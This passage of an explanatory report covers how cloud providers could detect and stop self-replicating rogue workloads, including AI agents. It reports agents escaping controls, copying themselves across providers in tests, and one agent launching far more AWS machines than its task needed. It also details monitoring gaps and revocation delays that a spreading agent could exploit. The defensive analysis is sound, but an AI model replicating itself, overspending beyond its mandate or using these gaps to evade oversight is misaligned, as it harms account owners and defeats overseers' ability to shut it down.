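# What cloud providers can do to halt a self-propagating rogue workload

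## What is a self-propagating rogue workload, and which parts of it can a cloud provider reach?

A self-propagating rogue workload is software that keeps starting copies of itself on computers that nobody has authorised it to use. Such software has existed for decades. Worms spread between machines without human help, and criminals have long run botnets, which are sets of hijacked computers under one operator. More recently, criminals have filled other people's rented machines with programs that mine cryptocurrency. The newest candidates are AI agents, which are AI models connected to tools that let them carry out many steps by themselves. With the right tools, an agent can get hold of a computer and start another copy of itself there. This concern became more concrete when a group of agents escaped their intended controls and together compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that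 hosts AI models for the public, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026).

Cloud providers, the companies that rent out computers over the internet, have no single off switch for a rogue workload. A company can turn off individual servers, as Axios notes, but strong AI systems run across many. Providers can also disable accounts and keys. How much of the workload they can reach this way depends on how the software got its machines and where its model runs.

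### How renting a cloud computer works

*The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), the US government's standard definition, lists self-service as the first trait of a cloud. A customer can obtain computing capacity "without requiring human interaction" with the provider and run arbitrary software on it while the provider meters the use. A program that holds the right key can therefore rent a machine as easily as a person can, and the system can fill the order without anyone at the provider reading it first.

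Each machine or disk that a cloud customer creates belongs to one account, where the charges also collect. Amazon Web Services (AWS), one of the handful of very large providers known as hyperscalers, describes an account as a formal business relationship. By default, nothing in one account can reach into another. Inside the account, the customer sets up identities, each with its own permissions and credentials. Credentials are the keys, passwords or tokens that prove to the system that a request is allowed. A valid credential works the same way for anyone who holds it, unless the customer has added further checks.

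Requests for machines go to the control plane, the interface through which customers create, change and delete what they rent. According to AWS's *Control planes and data planes*, the control plane then finds a physical computer with spare capacity, allocates a network interface, prepares a disk, generates credentials and adds firewall rules. The customer then has an instance, a virtual machine that behaves like a separate computer but may share hardware with others.

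Once an instance is running, it no longer needs the control plane. According to Capital One's *Advice for building resilient systems in AWS*, running instances continue even if the control plane fails or an operator shuts it off. Engineers want this for reliability, but it makes a rogue workload harder to halt. Revoking the credential that launched a machine prevents further launches with that credential but leaves the machine running.

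AWS rents out over 1,000 types of machine, called instances, and charges by the hour or second from when an instance starts running until the customer stops it (*Amazon EC2*). A program can therefore run up a large bill before its owner looks. Cross (2026), in *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network*, reported on an agent whose operator had asked it to scan a hobbyists' computer network. The agent launched five machines with 48 processors each and ran up $6,531 in 24 hours, for a job that a server costing $5 to $10 a month could have done. AWS later cut the bill to $1,894.

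AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model* divides responsibility for a rented machine at the virtualisation layer, the software that splits one physical computer into several virtual ones. AWS runs that layer and everything beneath it, including the physical security of the buildings. The customer manages the instance's operating system, its security updates, the applications and the firewall settings. AWS's Nitro server design also enforces this division technically. AWS states that no person or system can log in to Nitro host computers or read an instance's memory, and that maintenance staff have only a limited set of logged commands, none of which gives access to customer data.

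The provider can switch off any instance it hosts because it owns the host machine. It also knows which account launched the instance and how much that account owes, but it mostly has to infer what the instance is doing from the outside.

### What makes a workload rogue

A workload is any program or group of programs running on rented computers. It is rogue if it runs without the authority of whoever owns or pays for the machines, or if its operator no longer controls it. The agent in Cross's story was expensive but not rogue by this definition, because its operator had given it the access it used and could still stop it. The definition does not require harm. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, acknowledges that some self-spreading systems might spread widely while still being far from able to cause large-scale damage.

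Definitions in AI research tend to be narrower. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) counts an agent as self-replicating only if it deploys a complete working replica on other machines without human supervision. The replica must include the agent's code, its runtime environment and its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. *The Closing Window* uses the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" for systems that can also acquire computing power and adapt to shutdown attempts. Both definitions cover only agents that take their model with them. A cloud provider also has to deal with agents that copy only their instructions and keep using a model that runs elsewhere.

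Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* that nobody can contain a spreading agent at a single point, because every copy has to go. Ending an outbreak in one sweep does require removing every copy, but an outbreak also dies out over time if each copy starts fewer than one new copy on average before it is removed. Suppose each copy starts a new one every five hours on average. If copies survive for ten hours before someone removes them, each leaves two successors and the population grows. If they survive for four hours, each leaves 0.8 and the population shrinks to nothing, even though nobody ever found all the copies at once. A copy's survival time therefore matters as much as the ability to remove it.

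The arithmetic averages over everywhere the software can run, but one slow provider can keep copies running even while all the others remove them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an Australian government report, lists the lack of a central party with the standing to enforce shutdown across deployments as one of the conditions for what it calls rogue replication.

### Three routes to a machine

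The simplest way to get a machine is to rent one. The agent, or a person acting for it, opens an account and pays. The first machines may be free, since AWS gives new customers up to $200 in credits. After that the agent needs an income. *Personality self-replicators*, a March 2026 essay by the pseudonymous writer eggsyntax, describes many experiments in having agents earn money to support themselves, many of which failed. When the agent rents its machines, no customer has been robbed, so no victim will alert the provider. The provider is paid and has formally agreed to the arrangement, and the workload counts as rogue only because nobody controls it any more or because someone lied to open the account. The provider has full power over such an account but little reason to look at it. Identity checks at sign-up are the obvious defence, though they have limits.

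Stolen credentials let the software skip the sign-up and launch machines in an existing customer's account. The control plane treats the requests as the customer's own, and the customer is billed for them. The credential need not be stolen in the usual sense. *Personality self-replicators* gives a harmless example in which a user called Alice tells her agent to copy itself to DigitalOcean, a cloud company. While she sleeps, the agent uses her credentials to create a server there, copies its files across and starts the second copy. The requests reaching DigitalOcean could have looked exactly the same if Alice had not asked for the copy. She could still have stopped it in the morning by revoking the credential and deleting the server. The provider could have suspended her whole account, but that would also have stopped everything else she ran in it.

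Breaking into a machine that a customer already runs does not involve the control plane, so no launch appears in the records. Because the customer pays for the instance by the hour or second, extra work on it does not raise the instance charge. The intruder usually gets in through a weakness in the operating system or an application, which the customer is responsible for maintaining and the provider cannot inspect. The customer can clean or rebuild the machine. The provider can stop it, but that also stops whatever the customer was using it for. If the machine holds credentials for the customer's account, the intruder may also be able to launch new machines.

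### Agents that carry their weights and agents that call a hosted model

An agent that carries its own model weights has to transfer a lot of data to copy itself. A model with 500 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up a terabyte, which would take more than nine days to upload over a slow home connection of 10 megabits per second. Smaller models take less time to copy. The largest that Air and colleagues used in their copying tests, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, was about 119 gigabytes. It ran on two H100s, which are Nvidia chips for AI work, at a rental price of $5 to $8 an hour, or roughly $120 to $190 a day for each copy. Two smaller models ran on a single older chip at $1 to $2 an hour.

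Once the transfer is complete, such a copy runs without any AI company's services, so no AI company can turn it off. Its weak point is that it needs a machine with suitable AI chips. Air and colleagues note that only a small fraction of the servers reachable from the internet have them, which leaves far fewer machines it could break into and run on. It also needs weights it can copy. Models such as Claude and GPT run on their makers' servers, so an agent built on them cannot copy the model it is using. In the tests, those agents installed Qwen on the new machine instead. Unless someone steals a leading company's weights, an agent of this kind will therefore be running an open-weight model, which anyone can download.

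The other kind of agent is a small program that sends each step of its work to a large language model (LLM) hosted by an AI company and acts on the reply. A handful of text files distinguish one such agent from another. For agents built with OpenClaw, a popular open-source framework, eggsyntax puts these files at around 50 kilobytes, less than a two-millionth of the size of the Qwen weights. The rest of the software is free to download. The agent can run on a cheap machine, and from outside it resembles, in the essay's words, "just another cloud-hosted web app that makes LLM calls".

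An agent this light depends on an AI company to run its model. The company can refuse the agent's requests, and without replies the program on the cheap machine can do very little. The agent also needs a credential for the model service, and if it took one from a paying user, that user can cancel it. *Personality self-replicators* objects that an agent can switch to another company's model and make its requests harder to recognise. The objection is sound, but how much it matters depends on how many companies offer a good enough model. In March 2026 eggsyntax thought that only the most sophisticated models could sustain a long-running agent, which would leave few companies to persuade. As open-weight models become more capable, a refusal by any one company achieves less, because any firm with the chips can host them and the agent may eventually run one itself.

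### Who can act in each case

Combining the routes with the two kinds of agent, and adding machines outside any cloud, gives eight cases. The table lists who could cut off a copy after finding it.

| Where the copy runs | Agent carries its own weights | Agent calls a hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| In an account opened and paid for on the agent's behalf | Cloud provider | Cloud provider, AI company |
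| In a customer's account, through stolen credentials | Cloud provider, account owner | Cloud provider, account owner, AI company |
| On a customer's existing machine, after a break-in | Account owner; cloud provider, by stopping the customer's machine | Account owner; AI company; cloud provider, by stopping the customer's machine |
| On a machine outside any cloud | Nobody in the cloud | AI company |

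"Cloud provider" here means the company hosting a given copy of the workload. Air and colleagues ran one test across machines from three providers on three continents, and none of the three could have switched off the others' machines. Payment firms also have some leverage if the agent pays its own bills by card, and less if it pays in cryptocurrency.

The hardest case is a workload that runs entirely outside the cloud. *The Closing Window* argues that if a released model is small enough to run on an unmonitored cluster, preventing people from running it could become effectively impossible, and that a catastrophically dangerous model would very likely be that small. This is a forecast about future models, but some weaker models can already run on ordinary hardware. The two smaller models that copied themselves in tests by Air and colleagues fit on a high-end consumer graphics card. A cloud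 provider can do nothing about a copy on someone's own computer, but it can still refuse to rent that copy the machines it would need to multiply quickly.

In the other cases, a provider first has to detect the workload from outside a machine whose memory it may be unable to read. It then has to stop the running copies, preferably without ruining the customer whose account they occupy. Finally, it has to keep the same software from coming back under a new name or with another customer's key.

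## How would a provider notice a rogue workload?

A cloud provider can start with the records it already keeps of requests, spending and network traffic, which it can check without opening a customer's files. These records make a cryptocurrency miner fairly easy to spot. They are much less useful for detecting an AI model that quietly answers queries, because many paying customers run the same models on the same chips.

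### Requests for machines

The earliest sign is usually the request that creates a machine. AWS's CloudTrail service logs requests to the control plane, recording the user, account, time and source address. GuardDuty, AWS's threat-detection service, reads its own copy of those records, according to AWS's *GuardDuty foundational data sources*, so changing an account's CloudTrail settings does not cut off its access to them. GuardDuty raises an alert when someone uses a machine's credentials from outside AWS. It also raises one when a series of requests looks like an attack with stolen credentials, which AWS's *GuardDuty finding types* places in the highest severity class.

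The location of a new machine is a useful clue. AWS advises customers to turn on GuardDuty even in geographic regions they never use, because an intruder may create machines where the customer seldom looks. The type of machine can be just as useful. If an account has rented one small web server for three years and then requests eight machines with AI chips, the provider should probably ask why.

Both clues depend on comparison with the account's past activity, so they don't work for new accounts. They also produce false alarms whenever a business expands abroad or starts its first AI project. Neither clue helps detect a break-in to a machine that is already running, because the intruder doesn't launch a new one.

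Customers switch on GuardDuty for their own accounts and receive its findings. This helps a customer whose credentials have been stolen, but if a rogue agent had opened the account, the warnings would go to the agent. The provider would then have to run its own checks on the same records. It could do this because GuardDuty receives traffic records even from customers who have never set up traffic logging.

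### Spending, and the DN42 bill

Spending data can arrive late, as it did when an AI agent ran up $6,531 on AWS. In May 2026 its operator gave it an AWS credential and asked it to index DN42, a network on which hobbyists practise the routing technology of the internet's backbone. On 9 May the agent asked DN42's administrators to register it and said its AWS key would expire the following week, according to *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*, by the network engineer Lan Tian (2026).

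The agent decided the job required scanning at 20 gigabits per second with spare capacity. Besides its five large machines, it launched load balancers, which spread traffic between machines. According to *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails*, from the software news site InfoQ, it then applied its deployment template repeatedly, duplicating the whole set-up. The operator noticed about a day later, when the charge reached their card.

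The bill averages about $272 an hour over 24 hours. AWS says that AWS Budgets, which customers use to set spending alerts, typically updates every 8 to 12 hours. At $272 an hour, the agent could spend $2,200 to $3,300 between updates. AWS also warns that costs may pass the customer's threshold before the alert goes out. The underlying figures can be older still, because AWS promises only to refresh billing data at least once a day, according to its *Knowing the differences between Billing and Cost Explorer data*.

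CloudTrail records a launch within minutes, as InfoQ points out. Ten minutes at the same average rate would have cost about $45. An alert on launches of large machines could therefore have saved nearly all the money, but only if someone had set it up beforehand. The agent held a valid credential with full access to the account, so none of its requests broke a rule.

Cloud providers are starting to introduce faster spending controls. In July 2026 Google Cloud announced alerts based on early cost signals, and spending caps that take effect within minutes for AI services. The preview covers Google's hosted AI services and two services for running code without managing a server, according to *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls* (Nambi, 2026). It does not cover ordinary virtual machines, which were most of what the DN42 agent rented. AWS has begun offering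 a limited number of customers a monthly spending limit that pauses a project when the project reaches it.

Such controls will help most when a stolen key or a confused agent runs up unusually large charges. InfoQ also describes a three-person agency that usually paid $10 to $15 a month and was charged $14,000 in one day through LLMjacking, the use of stolen credentials to run AI models at someone else's expense. A careful rogue agent would spend much less. Running the largest model that Air and colleagues used in their copying tests would cost, per hour, at most about a thirtieth of what the DN42 agent spent on average. That amount would not stand out in an account that normally spends as much on AI chips.

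### Network traffic and complaints from outside

A provider carries its customers' traffic, so it can see where the traffic goes and how much there is, even when the contents are encrypted. AWS's GuardDuty analyzes records of this traffic, along with DNS queries, the lookups that turn a name such as example.com into a numerical address. *GuardDuty EC2 finding types* lists alerts for contact with known command-and-control servers, which criminals use to send instructions to hijacked machines, and for contact with addresses associated with cryptocurrency. It also lists alerts for port scans, password guessing, floods of traffic aimed at a target, and unusually large transfers to one remote host.

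Some of these alerts rely on a list of known bad addresses, and others on a history of normal behaviour. Software that uses a new address from a new machine may not trigger either kind. The alerts based on traffic records do not support IPv6, the newer format for internet addresses. GuardDuty also cannot monitor DNS queries if the customer uses a lookup service other than Amazon's, although AWS does flag a machine that suddenly starts using an unfamiliar public one.

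If an agent relies on a hosted model, its most informative traffic is its connection to the AI company. In *Signals in the Noise* (2026), Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues drew on interviews with 14 specialists to rate twelve possible traces of AI systems operating outside human control. They rated the detection value of traffic to model services as high and called it the most reliable structural detection point currently available. They rated constant activity at an inhuman pace lowest because it is easy to imitate.

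Traffic to a model service shows that a program uses AI, but not that it is rogue. Even identifying AI use takes some care, because harmless programs can behave like agents. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) tested detection methods on a Windows workstation running 12 synthetic agents, three AI components and nine harmless workloads. Some of the harmless workloads were "behavioural twins", copies of an agent's program that connected to a non-AI service instead. Two rules based on behaviour alone flagged every twin. A detector that also identified the remote service flagged none of them, and it found every agent in most of its runs. Only about one scan in three detected agents that connected intermittently.

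That detector ran on the workstation itself, where it could also inspect settings and installed software. A cloud provider usually has less information and a harder task. Many customers rent servers to run agents, so the provider needs to know whether anyone authorised a particular one.

Complaints from outside can alert a provider to a rogue workload. If a machine is scanning or attacking someone's network, that person can report the machine's address and the time, and the provider can look up the account behind it. In the DN42 case, participants were discussing the agent in their chat channel on the morning it first appeared. Within two hours, one of them was worrying about what "an index of the network" would involve. They understood what the agent was doing well before its operator saw the bill.

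However, a copy that pays for its own servers and doesn't interfere with other people may prompt no complaints. Outsiders also can't easily see a workload spreading from one cloud account to another. Bollinger and colleagues rated the feasibility of detecting unexpected connections or replication as low using public information, but high if regulators could obtain the companies' own records.

### Scanning a machine's memory

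Google Cloud's Virtual Machine Threat Detection can look inside a running machine by reading its memory from the hypervisor, the virtualisation layer beneath the customer's operating system. The customer doesn't need to install anything, and malware inside the machine has little chance to interfere with the scan. Google Cloud says the service scans each machine immediately after it is created and every 30 minutes after that. It also makes temporary copies of the machine's disks at least once a day and checks them for known malware.

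The memory scan checks program names, processor use, executed machine code and hashes of memory pages against signatures of known mining software. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from data, so identical software gives the same hash. Unlike the records discussed so far, the scan involves customer data. Google says automated systems process the memory contents and analyse only what they need to detect threats.

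The scans are half an hour apart, while the software in the earlier example takes five hours to copy itself, so the provider would usually find a copy before it had reproduced if the scanner recognised it. Recognition is the difficult part. The service also does not support machines with Arm processors, has limited coverage of miners on Windows, and cannot check disks that customers have encrypted with keys they manage themselves.

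AWS's Nitro design rules out reading a machine's memory from outside. The company's closest equivalent is GuardDuty Runtime Monitoring, in which a program on the customer's machine reports what the operating system is doing. The program gives a much more detailed view than traffic records, but it is also exposed to intruders on the machine. AWS's *GuardDuty Runtime Monitoring finding types* warns that a malicious actor may control some fields in the logs, such as file paths. Someone who rents a machine to run a rogue workload also has no reason to install the program.

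### Why a miner stands out and a rogue model does not

To earn coins, mining software must perform a particular public calculation without changing it. The calculation's fixed numbers appear in the machine's memory, where Google's scanner looks for them. Miners also commonly work through a pool, a server that divides the work and proceeds among many machines, and communicate with it using one of a few standard protocols.

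*CryptoCatch* (2026) first picks out connections whose timing and volume resemble mining, then contacts the suspected pool and tries the opening exchange of a mining protocol. If the server completes the exchange, that more or less confirms the suspicion. The traffic classifier's F1 score, which combines the share of mining it caught with the share of its alerts that were right, was 0.99 out of 1. The paper puts the usual false-positive rate in the industry at around 30% and reports that contacting the suspected pool brought it below 5%.

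Cloud companies have had good reason to build tools to detect cryptocurrency mining in particular. When Google introduced its memory scanner, Google Cloud's *Protecting customers against cryptomining threats with VM Threat Detection* reported that intruders had used 86% of compromised cloud instances for mining.

A rogue AI model has no such signature. A provider could take a hash of the Qwen weights and search for it in memory, but the search would turn up every customer who runs Qwen. Light agents differ from one another in a few text files, which are easier to tell apart, but those files can change from one copy to the next. Once a provider had caught one agent, it would be worth searching for exact copies, but that search would not help it find the first one. No reading taken from the machine shows who, if anyone, controls it.

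### Telling AI workloads apart by chip readings and power

Researchers have made good progress on the narrower problem of telling whether a chip is training an AI model or doing something else, such as inference. Training adjusts a model's weights, while inference runs the finished model to answer queries. Most of this research aims to verify future agreements to limit large training runs, but a cloud provider could use some of the same methods on its own customers.

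*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) is the study closest to a provider's situation. One of the adversaries it considers is a cloud customer who disguises training as other work. Rahman and Tajdari collected nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, including power draw, temperature and memory use, once a second over 1,404 runs. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 instead of trusting the chip's own readings. For *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a whole data centre and metered its power supply.

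| Study | What it measured | Ordinary workloads | Disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine on-chip readings, once a second, on nine GPU models | 98.2% accuracy at telling training from other work, with 3.06% false positives | 43–87% detected for disguises designed with knowledge of an earlier classifier |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current drawn by one chip, ten million times a second | 97% accuracy at separating training, inference and non-AI work | At least 99% detected for three disguises; 48–88% for a fourth, or at least 98% with an added rule |
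| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power of a whole data centre, 20 times a second | At least 96% of training runs detected, with 1% false alarms | Up to 73% of five-minute observations missed, but at least 87% of runs caught over a day |

The methods work because training has a repeating physical pattern. Each round includes a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the weights and takes about twice as much computation as running the model forward. The chips then update the weights. In a large run, they also pause to exchange results, so the power draw of the whole building rises and falls about once a second. An operator can blur this pattern, but the four disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by 28% to 69%.

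Even a perfect classifier would put a rogue agent in the same category as models that answer queries for paying customers, because both are doing inference. Classifiers could still expose a workload that doesn't match an account's usual use. If an account's machines have rendered video for a year and one starts running a language model, the owner may want to know. Classifiers could also reveal a rogue agent that had begun to train models, though most copies would have no need to.

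Each method also has practical limits. Rahman and Tajdari's results hold only if nobody has tampered with the readings. Tampering would be harder for a customer who controls only the software on a rented machine than for a company that owns the hardware. Gargiulo and Kulp's probe avoids this problem, but they tested only one chip, and a provider would need to fit a probe to each chip it wanted to watch. A whole-building meter cannot show which customer is responsible. Kimpson and colleagues add that other loads with a similar cycle also set off their detector.

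### What confidential computing hides

Confidential computing encrypts a machine's memory so that even the provider cannot read it. Customers with medical or financial records have good reason to want this, as does a company worried about someone stealing its model. Google's memory scanner does not work on these machines because, as Google Cloud explains, the hardware encrypts the contents of memory as they move in and out of the processor, so the hypervisor cannot usefully read them.

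When a confidential machine encrypts its memory, the provider still has its records of requests, spending and traffic, and it can still measure how much power the chips draw. It might therefore still detect a rogue miner when the miner contacts a pool. For a rogue model, losing the memory scanner matters little at this stage, because the scanner had no signature for it anyway. The loss matters more later, when the provider suspects a particular machine and wants to confirm what is running on it.

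Physical measurements might fill part of that gap, but they also raise privacy problems. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier work in which researchers used such physical signals to recover the design and weights of AI models. A sensitive enough probe could therefore expose some of what the encryption was meant to protect.

### Why most alerts would be false

Rogue AI workloads are presumably still very rare, so even an accurate detector is hard to use. Suppose a provider has one million customer accounts, ten of which contain a rogue workload. Its detector catches 95% of the rogue accounts and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others. These numbers are invented, and the detector's assumed accuracy is optimistic.

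- Correct alerts: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- False alarms: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000
- Share of alerts that are correct: 9.5 ÷ 1,009.5 ≈ 0.9%

Fewer than one alert in a hundred is correct. Catching all ten rogue accounts instead of 95% of them would raise that share only to about 1%. Reducing false alarms matters far more. For half of the alerts to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in every 105,000 innocent accounts.

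The same arithmetic helps explain why detecting mining is worthwhile. If 1,000 of the million accounts were mining, the same detector would produce 950 correct alerts and roughly 1,000 false ones, so about half the alerts an analyst opened would identify a real miner.

Published error rates are mostly much higher than 0.1%. At the 3.06% false-positive rate that Rahman and Tajdari measured, a million innocent accounts would set off 30,600 false alarms. They note that a provider can raise the threshold to spare legitimate customers, but it would then miss more of what it is looking for. False alarms also add up when a test is repeated. A rate of 1% for every five minutes, as in the basic test by Kimpson and colleagues, comes to about three false alarms a day at each site. For this reason, they also judged whole days of data together, which allowed a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run.

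A second check can help a great deal if it makes different mistakes from the first. If the provider ran another test with the same error rates on the 1,009 or so flagged accounts, and its errors were unrelated to the first test's, about nine rogue accounts and one innocent one would remain. But real signals tend to be wrong about the same accounts. An honest customer who launches a first AI project in a new region will set off the alerts for location, machine type and spending at once. CryptoCatch's second step works well because it tests something the first doesn't, whether the server at the other end is a mining pool.

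When a provider suspects a rogue agent, the most natural second check is to ask the customer. That should work if the customer's credential was stolen, but it works badly if the agent opened the account and answers the email itself.

People can investigate the remaining alerts, but at ten minutes each, the million-account example would require about 168 hours of work. A provider in a hurry might instead suspend every flagged account automatically, but this would cut off about 1,000 innocent customers to stop nine or ten rogue workloads.

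## How does a provider stop a workload it has found?

A provider that has found a rogue workload can do anything from restricting one key to deleting everything in the account. Mild measures leave much of the workload running, but harsh ones can ruin an innocent customer. A hypothetical case shows what each measure does.

A design studio rents one web server in Frankfurt for its online shop. A developer there accidentally publishes the studio's access key, and an AI agent that nobody controls finds it. The agent starts twelve machines with AI chips, three each in Frankfurt, Ohio, Singapore and São Paulo, and runs a copy of itself on each. It also creates a new user in the studio's account and schedules a job that replaces any machine that disappears. It then saves an image, a stored copy of a machine's disk that can be used to start more machines, and puts a second copy in another customer's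 account. The provider notices forty minutes later.

| Measure | What it stops | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict the stolen key | New machines ordered with that key | The twelve machines, open sessions, the new user, the scheduled job |
| Revoke open sessions | Requests made with short-lived tokens | The twelve machines, the new user, the scheduled job |
| Freeze quotas | Any additional machine in the account | The twelve machines |
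| Block network traffic | Copying to other machines, contact with a hosted model | Programs that need no connection |
| Stop or isolate the machines | The twelve copies | The image, and any user or job the provider missed |
| Suspend the account | Everything running in it, including the shop | Stored disks and images, copies in other accounts |
| Delete disks and images | Restarts from this account | Copies in other accounts and at other providers |

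### Restricting the stolen key

An access key like the one the studio lost works until someone disables it. Disabling it immediately is the surest remedy, but the shop may depend on the same key. AWS therefore has a milder measure for leaked keys, called a quarantine. AWS attaches a policy, which is a list of permission rules, to the user the key belongs to.

The current version, which AWS last edited in March 2026, denies nearly a hundred actions. The user can no longer start machines, create users or roles, call the AI models that AWS hosts, or detach the policy. AWS says the aim is to limit fraudulent charges "while not impacting the existing resources", so the agent's twelve machines would keep running.

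A list of forbidden actions blocks only the actions on it. *AWS Launches Improvements for Key Quarantine Policy* (Clark, 2024) reported that AWS had just added about 29 actions and that the policy still covered only a limited set. A longer list also does more harm to honest users. The current list forbids reading stored files, so if the shop uses the leaked key to fetch its product pictures, they will disappear from its site.

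The best evidence on whether quarantine arrives in time comes from a 2023 experiment described in *CloudKeys in the Air*. Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, deliberately published AWS keys on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. GitHub's scanner spotted the keys and alerted AWS, which quarantined them within two minutes. Just under four minutes after one quarantine, a thief's program, part of a campaign Unit 42 named EleKtra-Leak, began exploring the account.

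The researchers then replaced the quarantine policy with the original permissions to see what the thief would do. The program made more than 400 requests across several regions in seven minutes and launched large machines to mine cryptocurrency. Unit 42 concluded that the quarantine would have prevented this attack.

The campaign continued despite the quarantine. Between 30 August and 6 October 2023, Unit 42 counted 474 miners that probably ran on other victims' machines. It suspected that those victims' keys had leaked somewhere GitHub's scanner did not cover, in which case nobody would have alerted AWS.

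Thieves may also have become faster. An article on longform.social with no visible author describes a thief who took credentials from a settings file on a web server and first used them 28 seconds later. A quarantine applied after two minutes would have come too late. Theft from a private server also leaves no public leak for the provider to find, so the provider would have to notice the misuse instead.

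### Why a token can outlive the key that produced it

Programs often use a permanent key only to obtain temporary ones. Google's command-line tool, for example, can store a private key and use it to periodically request a new access token, according to Google Cloud. The program then sends the token, not the key, to the services it uses.

The token contains an expiry time and a digital signature. ERNW's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) explains how this works with Entra ID, Microsoft's sign-in system. A service that receives a token checks the signature and reads the expiry time and permissions from the token, without querying Entra ID for changes. This saves a query on every request, but it means that if the agent obtains a one-hour token at 10:00 and the studio deletes the key at 10:05, the token may still work until 11:00.

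Google Cloud's tokens for service accounts, which are identities for programs, last up to 60 minutes by default and up to 12 hours if the customer has extended them. Google Cloud states that nobody can revoke these tokens, but the customer can take away the account's rights by disabling it or denying its permissions. Disabling the account immediately cuts off every program that uses it, including legitimate ones. Google tells customers to wait at least an hour before enabling it again, so that any stolen token has time to expire.

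According to AWS, its temporary credentials last one hour by default and up to 12 hours. Customers get many of them by assuming a role, which is a set of permissions that several people or programs can borrow. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* describes a button that denies all access to sessions that began before a given moment. The denial also covers sessions that begin within roughly 30 seconds after that moment, because it takes time to reach every region.

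The button affects everyone using the role. Legitimate users can sign in again, but so can the agent if it still has a working key, so the studio has to disable the key before ending the sessions. AWS also says that nobody can change the permissions of certain temporary credentials created by the root user, the account's original login, which has full access. If a thief had that login, the provider would probably need a harsher measure.

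Microsoft has tried to close the gap by having its sign-in system notify other services of changes, such as an administrator disabling a user. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation* explains that a service can then reject the user's token before it expires. Microsoft says it first tried shorter token lifetimes, but these made services less reliable without eliminating the risk.

Revocation under the new system is supposed to be nearly immediate, but it can take up to 15 minutes. In exchange, Microsoft lets tokens in these sessions last up to 28 hours instead of the usual one hour. That is a good trade as long as the notification arrives, but if it doesn't, a stolen token may work for much longer than before.

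The system covers much less for programs. It applies only to requests sent to Microsoft Graph, the interface to a company's directory and Microsoft 365 data, according to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*. Developers must opt in, and the identities that Azure manages for its own machines do not qualify. Requests to start machines in Azure go through a different interface, so a token stolen for that purpose could work for its full one-hour lifetime unless the customer removed the permissions behind it. Despite this gap, Microsoft was promoting the feature as "instant revocation" in August 2026, as Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) noted.

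### How long a deleted key keeps working

Deleting a permanent key also takes time to work, because the provider has to pass the change to servers around the world. In *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, Leon measured the delay for the simple keys that programs use to call Google services such as Maps and Gemini, its AI model. In each of ten trials, he deleted a key and sent three to five requests a second until none succeeded. The keys kept working for 8 to 23 minutes, with a median of about 16. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests still succeeded in one trial and 5% in another.

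Google closed Leon's report without a fix, saying such delays are a known property of the system. Yet it revokes other credentials much faster. Leon found that a service account key stopped working about five seconds after deletion, and a newer type of Gemini key after about a minute. For AWS, Leon cites earlier work by Eduard Agavriloae, who found that keys still worked for four seconds after deletion, long enough to be used to create new credentials.

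| | AWS | Google Cloud | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual token lifetime | 1 hour | Up to 60 minutes | 1 hour |
| Longest token lifetime | 12 hours | 12 hours | 28 hours with continuous access evaluation |
| Way to cut a token off early | Deny sessions that began before a set time | Disable the service account or deny its permissions | Continuous access evaluation, where the service supports it |
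| Delay before that works | About 30 seconds allowed | Not stated | Up to 15 minutes |
| Measured delay after deleting a key | 4 seconds | 5 seconds for service account keys; 8–23 minutes for older API keys | No measurement found |

The EleKtra-Leak program made nearly one request a second. At that pace, it could make about four requests during a four-second delay, and about 3,400 with a token that remains valid for another hour. Even four may be too many if one creates a new user with its own key.

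The Google keys that are slow to stop working after deletion matter most for agents that call a hosted model. Such an agent could keep using Gemini for a quarter of an hour after the owner deleted the key.

### Why the machines keep running

Suppose the studio has now disabled the stolen key and revoked every session. All twelve machines are still running, because starting a machine requires a credential but keeping it running does not. The copies of the agent on those machines can still search for other computers to break into, and the studio is still paying for the machines.

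The machines may also have their own credentials. A customer can give a machine an identity, and programs on it then find their credentials automatically, as Google Cloud describes. If the agent gave the twelve machines identities when it launched them, they could keep collecting fresh tokens long after the stolen key stopped working.

The agent's new user is also unaffected, since it has a different key. Once customers have revoked a compromised credential, Google Cloud tells them to search for everything that identity did and to check for new keys, new users and new keys for logging in to machines. Each discovery requires another search, so if the stolen key created a user and that user created the scheduled job, the studio has to follow the records from one to the next. If it misses one identity with enough permissions, it may have to start again.

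Revoking credentials can contain a workload that launches machines through the control plane, and defenders used this method against the escaped agents of July 2026. To end the workload, someone must also stop the machines it is already running on.

### Freezing quotas and blocking traffic

A quota limits how much of a resource an account can use, such as the number of processors it can rent in one region. If the provider lowers the studio's quotas to the studio's current usage, the agent cannot use any credential, even one nobody has found yet, to add machines. The provider would need to do this in every region, not just the four where the agent is active.

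Quotas also restrict legitimate use, but they give the provider time with fairly little disruption. The shop keeps running, although it cannot add servers if it suddenly gets busy, which can be a serious problem for a customer that is growing quickly. Railway, a company that hosts other people's applications, had an incident in 2023 that its founder, Jake Cooper, blamed on Google automatically lowering its quota and then refusing to raise it, according to The Stack's *Google Cloud goes rogue again, cuts off $2m/month customer without warning*.

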